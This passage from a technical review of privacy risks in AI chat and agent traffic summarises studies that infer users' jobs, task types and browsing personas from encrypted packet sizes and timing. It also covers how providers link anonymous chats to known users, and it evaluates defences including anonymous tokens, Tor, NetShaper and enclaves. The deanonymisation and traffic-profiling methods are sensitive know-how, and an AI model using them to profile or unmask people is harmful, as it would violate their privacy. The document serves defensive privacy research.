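| 49 survey participants | 46.3% | 69.1% | 67.3% |

For the survey participants, the attack's accuracy with three guesses is barely better than this simple rule's. Its first-guess accuracy is stronger evidence, since always answering "manager" would be right only 26.5% of the time. The attack did particularly well with medical workers, though there were only six of them, and poorly with people in legal services and manual work.

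In both groups, accuracy rose as the observer saw more of the user's agents, and almost in line with how reliably the observer could recognise each agent. This supports the idea that a profile builds up over time. However, the random errors probably make profiling look easier than it would be, since a real observer might make the same mistake about an agent every time.

### Teams of agents working on one task

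Evidence can build up within a single task, as it did with the agent teams that Pouryousef and colleagues studied. Their benchmark covered ten types of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning, with 15 tasks of each type. Teams of two to five agents worked on the tasks, and the observer saw the agents' traffic to the model but not the messages between agents.

The abstract reports up to 90.7% accuracy in recognising the type of task. The detailed results are lower, at 85.3% for teams whose members all communicated directly and 86.0% for teams with a central planner. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

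Traffic from one agent was often enough. In teams with a planner, it gave 78.0% accuracy, and adding traffic from up to three more agents raised that to 85.9%. The gain was larger in teams without a planner, where the first agent revealed less. Additional observations therefore help most when the first leaves much uncertainty.

Pouryousef and colleagues also removed every measurement based on message size. From the messages' timing, order and direction, the classifier still recognised the type of task 54.0% of the time without a planner and 58.7% with one. Perfect padding would leave it more than five times as accurate as guessing, because padding doesn't hide the pattern created by the way a team divides up its work.

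That pattern also depends on how the team is organised. A classifier trained on one kind of team and tested on the other was right only 52.0% of the time, compared with 83.0% when it was trained and tested on the same kind. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, so a real observer who didn't know the user's software would probably do worse than the main results suggest.

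### Recognising how someone browses

An observer might also recognise a user by their habits, whatever the subject. Song, Wang and Martin (2026) tested this on ordinary websites in *PersonaFingerprint*. They wrote 15 descriptions of people, such as a price-sensitive shopper, a sceptical fact-checker and a student looking for entertainment. AI agents followed these descriptions while browsing ten sites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn.

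The classifier received 1,000 consecutive packets at a time and used only their size, direction and timing. With traffic from all ten sites mixed together, it matched the packets to the right description about 84% of the time. There were 16 possible answers, including "none of these", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

That accuracy required a lot of training data. It was 55% with 500 examples of each description and 84% with 5,000. The classifier also wrongly matched about a third of the samples from new descriptions to one of the 15 it was trained on.

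No human users took part. The agents kept to their descriptions throughout, whereas a person may compare prices carefully in the morning and skim videos in the evening, so the results may be a better guide to AI agents with fixed instructions than to people. Song and colleagues also judged each set of packets separately, so they didn't measure how much more an observer would learn by combining several sets from the same user.

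### The missing test on ordinary chats

None of these studies followed one person's ordinary chats over several turns or days and measured what a network observer could learn from them together. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which in November 2026 summarised research on encrypted AI traffic, lists attacks on single answers, individual agents and teams of agents, but no test of this kind.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues, like McDonald and Bar Or, expected longer chats to leak more. They preferred prompts that needed only one exchange because they considered these harder to identify than conversations, which can reveal a little more with each turn.

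Carlini and Nasr's simulated conversations are the nearest substitute, but each covered only medicine or only programming. A real user might ask about a new medicine, then a recipe, then a letter to an insurer. The observer would have to work out which answers were related before combining what they revealed.

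## What would protect a whole session instead of one prompt?

To protect a whole session, a defence has to do something that per-query obfuscation doesn't, such as stopping the provider from linking one person's prompts, smoothing out the traffic that a network observer records, or keeping the text from the provider. Decoys that follow a realistic pattern and noise that the software stores and reuses also work across queries, but such decoys are hard to write for free text, and stored noise only protects facts that the software recognises.

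| Defence | Observer it works against | What that observer still sees | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay with anonymous tokens | Provider | The text of every chat | The text of real AI chats |
| Tor | Provider and network observer | Provider: the text. Network observer: the number and timing of cells | Web traffic |
| Constant rate, fixed lengths | Network observer | That a connection is open, and for how long | Web traffic, with calculations for AI answers |
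| NetShaper | Network observer | Noisy traffic volumes, IP addresses | Video and web traffic |
| Confidential or encrypted computing | Provider | When requests arrive and how much work they take | AI models, but not their network traffic |
| Local model | Both | Nothing, unless the model uses the internet | No chat traffic to test |

### Separating the request from the user

An Oblivious HTTP relay hides the user's IP address from the company that reads the request. But a company that runs a restricted or paid service also has to check that each request comes from a customer, and an ordinary login would restore the link that the relay removed. Anonymous access tokens get round this with a blind signature, which lets the service sign a token without seeing it. In a simplified version, the service has a public key (n, e) and a private key d. The user's device picks a token number m and a random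 number r, and all the arithmetic is modulo n:

1. The device logs in and sends m × rᵉ, which looks random to the service.
2. The service returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ, which equals mᵈ × r.
3. The device divides by r, leaving mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

Later the device presents m and mᵈ without logging in. The service can check the signature by raising it to the power e, but it hadn't seen either number before, so it can't tell which customer received the token.

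Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, uses blind signatures, according to the data-security company IronCore Labs. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a device first proves it is entitled to use the service and receives one token. It then exchanges this token through an Oblivious HTTP relay for a batch of one-time tokens. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed partially blind signatures for online AI services. These let the service see an agreed part of the token, such as an expiry date.

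Google's Private AI Compute, which followed in November 2025, also uses anonymous tokens and relays run by other companies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security firm NCC Group (2025) audited the system and found timing differences in the relay that might unmask users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once, which makes the timing noisy. That is reasonable for a busy service, but a relay with few users would provide less protection.

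Other services put a relay in front of models that they don't run themselves. In OpenGradient's documented design, the relay's operator sees the user's IP address and which model they want. A gateway inside protected hardware decrypts the prompt and passes it to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can read it but can't see who sent it. In ProxyGPT (Pham et al., 2024), volunteers pass prompts on to chatbots that require an account. The operators of many simpler proxies can read the prompts too. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils et al., 2026) points out that users have no formal proof that these operators handle prompts properly.

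Tor hides the user's address from the provider without relying on a single relay operator, but it slows the connection. The provider can still link prompts sent from the same account, and many providers require a login. Tor also hides the provider's address from the user's internet company, although website fingerprinting may still reveal which service the user is visiting.

Tor should hide the lengths of individual tokens, because a message carrying one token will usually fit into a single 512-byte cell. An observer could still see the number of cells and the gaps between them. Pouryousef and colleagues could often recognise the type of task from timing alone, but the traffic they studied did not have the variable delays that Tor adds. None of the studies of AI traffic described earlier recorded chats over Tor, so how well Tor protects them is unknown.

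### How the text restores the link

Using a new token for every message does little within one chat, because each request normally repeats the earlier messages. Relays and tokens can keep an observer from linking one chat to another, but only if the chats themselves don't show that the same person wrote them.

Ken Liu, who helped create the anonymous chat service Open Anonymity, explains the difficulty in Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren't Private (And How "Unlinkable Inference" Can Help)*. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so the question is mainly sensitive if the provider knows who is asking. But if someone uploads a CV and then spends an hour discussing their problems as they would with a therapist, removing the account name won't make them anonymous.

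Pham and colleagues measured how often a provider could connect anonymous chats to users it already knew. They used 172,509 conversations by 25,357 WildChat users, and 3,989 by 146 software developers working with AI coding agents. They treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and assumed the provider knew who wrote the earlier chats, as if everyone had switched to a proxy on the same day. Software converted each chat into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and matched it to the most similar chats on record.

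The matching was set so that the provider would wrongly recognise no more than 10% of the people it had no records of. The provider then correctly identified at least one chat for about 50–75% of the known developers and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing did so for no more than 5% of the developers and 1% of the WildChat users.

The developers' result comes from only about 30 people, and programmers often return to the same project, which makes their chats easier to match. For WildChat, at least half of the provider's identifications would be false if a proxy had equal numbers of known and unknown users and the provider identified 10% of the known users but also wrongly recognised 10% of the unknown ones. The same calculation for the developers gives up to 83–88% correct identifications.

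This test counts a user as identified if the provider connects even one chat to them, so each further chat is another chance to be recognised. That probably explains why neither of two prompt-rewriting tools substantially reduced the number of people identified. One made all the text formal, and the other, based on Open Anonymity's own software, replaced identifying details and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capital letters. Writing style may still help identify people, since a method that compared four-character strings sometimes did as well on WildChat as one that used embeddings. Older records were less useful to the provider, perhaps because people's interests and habits had changed.

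The provider can also rebuild part of a session without learning anyone's name. Pham and colleagues used software to group the anonymous chats by author. On a scale that combines precision and recall, it scored about 0.45–0.6 for the developers and 0.4–0.5 for WildChat, compared with about 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines. The PromptEmbad defence, which adds a passage to each chat to make it appear to be about something else, disrupted the grouping most. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could check for such passages.

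### Sending traffic at a constant rate

Relays leave the size and timing of messages on the user's own connection largely unchanged. Sending equal-sized messages at a fixed rate removes the variation in both, while random padding only adds noise that largely averages out.

On the web, this adds a lot of traffic. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* reports that BuFLO, an early defence of this type, more than doubled traffic. Carlini and Nasr estimated a much smaller increase for AI answers, but their estimate covers only the time when the model is writing.

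Even if the service sent each answer in one piece and padded all answers to the same length, a network observer could count the prompts and see when the user sent each one. To hide this, traffic would have to continue in both directions while the user reads, types or sleeps. Text would need little data, since one 200-byte message every 80 milliseconds comes to 9 megabytes an hour in each direction. But a large provider would have to keep millions of these connections busy, and a 3-megabyte photograph would take 20 minutes to upload at that rate.

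Some defences for web traffic add less overhead. *Structural Decomposability* cites WF-A2D, which had a 97% success rate against seven attacks and added less than 2% to the traffic. It belongs to a family of defences that alter traffic to mislead classifiers. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) object in *NetShaper* that these defences work against specific classifiers, whereas a guarantee should also hold against future ones.

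### NetShaper's guarantee for a window of time

Their own system, NetShaper, applies differential privacy to the flow of traffic. The user's data passes through a tunnel with NetShaper software at both ends. At each end, the software holds outgoing bytes in a queue and repeats these steps at fixed intervals, for example once a second:

1. It measures the length of the queue and adds a random number to the result.
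2. It sends that many bytes, including dummy bytes if the queue is too short.
3. If the random number was negative, some real bytes stay in the queue until a later interval.

Random padding only enlarges the messages an application already sends. NetShaper controls how much to send and when, and the timing doesn't depend on the content. It also limits how much an observer can learn from the traffic volumes still visible.

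The guarantee compares two streams of traffic whose volumes differ by no more than a chosen amount, Δ, within any window of a few seconds. For any set R of traffic patterns the observer might see,

Pr[pattern in R | stream 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[pattern in R | stream 2] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails. Sabzi and colleagues set it to one in a million. The noise in each interval has a standard deviation of

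σ = (Δ ÷ ε) × √(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ))

where ε is the value for that one interval. With ε = 1, this comes to about 5.3 × Δ. Suppose an AI answer has 300 tokens and each arrives in a 200-byte message, for a total of 60 kilobytes. Hiding a difference that large would take noise with a standard deviation of about 320 kilobytes, over five times the size of the answer. NetShaper limits the size of each burst so that a large random number doesn't waste too much traffic.

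The guarantee weakens as a session goes on, though more slowly than if the ε values simply added up. In one setting, ε was 1 for each five-second window, so basic composition would give a total of 60 for a five-minute video. A tighter calculation gave 8.92 for the same length and 38.8 for an hour. But an ε of 8.92 allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 7,500, so the formal guarantee is weak for a long session.

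In practice, NetShaper did much better than that limit suggests. Sabzi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 40 videos, and without protection it was right 99% of the time. NetShaper defeated the classifier with ε values up to about 1,000, which are far too high for a meaningful guarantee but require much less noise. This is good evidence that NetShaper protects against an observer who judges one video at a time. They did not test an observer who combined several visits by one user.

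NetShaper's delay would be acceptable for chat. A small reply took about 30 milliseconds on average when data went out every 10 milliseconds, and about 77 when it went out every 100. Longer intervals help privacy because they need fewer noisy measurements. The extra traffic is harder to justify for one person than for a group sharing a tunnel, because the same noise can protect everyone in the group. NetShaper added less traffic than Pacer, an earlier system that pads each item to the largest size, only when at least 11 people shared a tunnel for video, or more than 40 for web pages.

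An office could run one end of such a tunnel for all its staff, but the AI provider would have to run the other. If a VPN company ran it instead, an observer between that company and the provider would see unshaped traffic. Sabzi and colleagues tested NetShaper only on videos and web pages, and their guarantee does not cover observation of IP addresses. McDonald and Bar Or mention NetShaper as a possible defence for AI chats but did not test it, and Pouryousef and colleagues leave adaptive shaping of chat traffic to future work.

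### Hiding the text from the company that runs the model

Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the operator. The enclave signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The user's device checks the signed fingerprint before sending anything, and encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can read it.

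An enclave can protect a session even if the requests are linkable, provided that it keeps no record of them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the system not to retain a user's data after returning the answer. Resending the chat history then matters much less, because the enclave discards it each time. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension of the system to Google's servers with Intel and Nvidia hardware. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks. Meta's Private Processing has similar aims, according to InfoQ (2025).

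Users still have to trust the hardware and the people who check the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review, called Apple's design far better than many others. But the company's staff had also shown that attackers can alter a model's software or replace its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while the system is running. Apple lets outside researchers inspect its software. Google had an auditor review Private AI Compute for its first release and said that deeper independent checks would follow. A commenter quoted by InfoQ was concerned that the chip's manufacturer holds the keys and might have to share access.

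Enclaves can also leak through side channels. An earlier attack, TDXRay, could reconstruct prompts by watching the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *OTRO* (2026) presents a defence that hides which parts of memory the tokenizer reads. It makes the tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Since tokenizing normally takes about 7% of the wait for the first token, that wait would slightly more than double.

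Running a whole model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor is slow, so two recent systems use a faster graphics processor (GPU) outside it for the heaviest calculations. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, describe Talaria. The enclave turns the prompt into a table of numbers, E, and adds a random mask, M. The GPU multiplies the masked table by the model's weights, W, and returns

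(E + M) × W = E × W + M × W

The enclave computes M × W using values prepared beforehand, then subtracts it to get the exact result. In tests of known attacks, masking reduced the share of tokens an attacker could recover, from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) uses differentially private noise as the mask. Unlike the character noise described earlier, this noise doesn't damage the text, because the enclave removes its effect before continuing. The system was nearly twice as fast as one running everything in the enclave. An attacker recovered almost 80% of a prompt without the noise, but with it the recovered text overlapped with the prompt no more than an unrelated prompt would. The team tested models with three and four billion parameters, much smaller than the leading hosted models. Both teams excluded side-channel attacks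 on the enclave.

Encrypted computation removes the need to trust an enclave. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers it can't read. For example, it can add an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 to get an encrypted 5. A language model needs billions of such steps for each token. Batan Arachchige and colleagues say that these methods require heavy computation and changes to the model. Pham and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for normal use or too restricted in which models they support.

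Neither method changes what a network observer sees, so a service that streams its answers also has to shape its traffic. A sample request in OpenGradient's documentation turns streaming off, which would hide the individual tokens but not the length of the answer. The evaluations of Talaria and SpliTEE measured what the provider could recover and did not include a network observer.

### Running the model locally

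A model on the user's own computer avoids both problems because no prompt reaches a provider and there is no chat traffic to record. The exception is an agent that searches the web, since the sites it visits can reveal the question. Anyone with access to the computer can also read the chats stored on it.

The main drawbacks of running a model locally are hardware demands and lower quality. Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider the best hosted models too demanding for users' devices, and the models' owners don't want to release them. Liu thinks downloadable models are already good enough for most personal questions, leaving perhaps 10 or 20 that need a stronger one. These views are compatible because a model that fits on a laptop need not be the best to explain a medical letter.

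Liu suggests combining the two approaches. The user would trust a local model, or one in an enclave, with all their information. When a task needed a stronger model, the trusted model would send it only the necessary details, through an anonymous connection. For example, Nora Lindqvist's local model could store her medicines and past seizures, and send the hosted model a general question about driving rules for people with epilepsy. The conversation would stay on her computer, so the hosted model would not need the earlier messages.

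This would remove the most obvious link between her questions, but the local model would have to choose the right details to leave out. If its questions mentioned epilepsy and the same unusual medicine every week, the provider might still link them. Liu described the idea as the project's next stage and gave no measurements of how well it hides a user over time.
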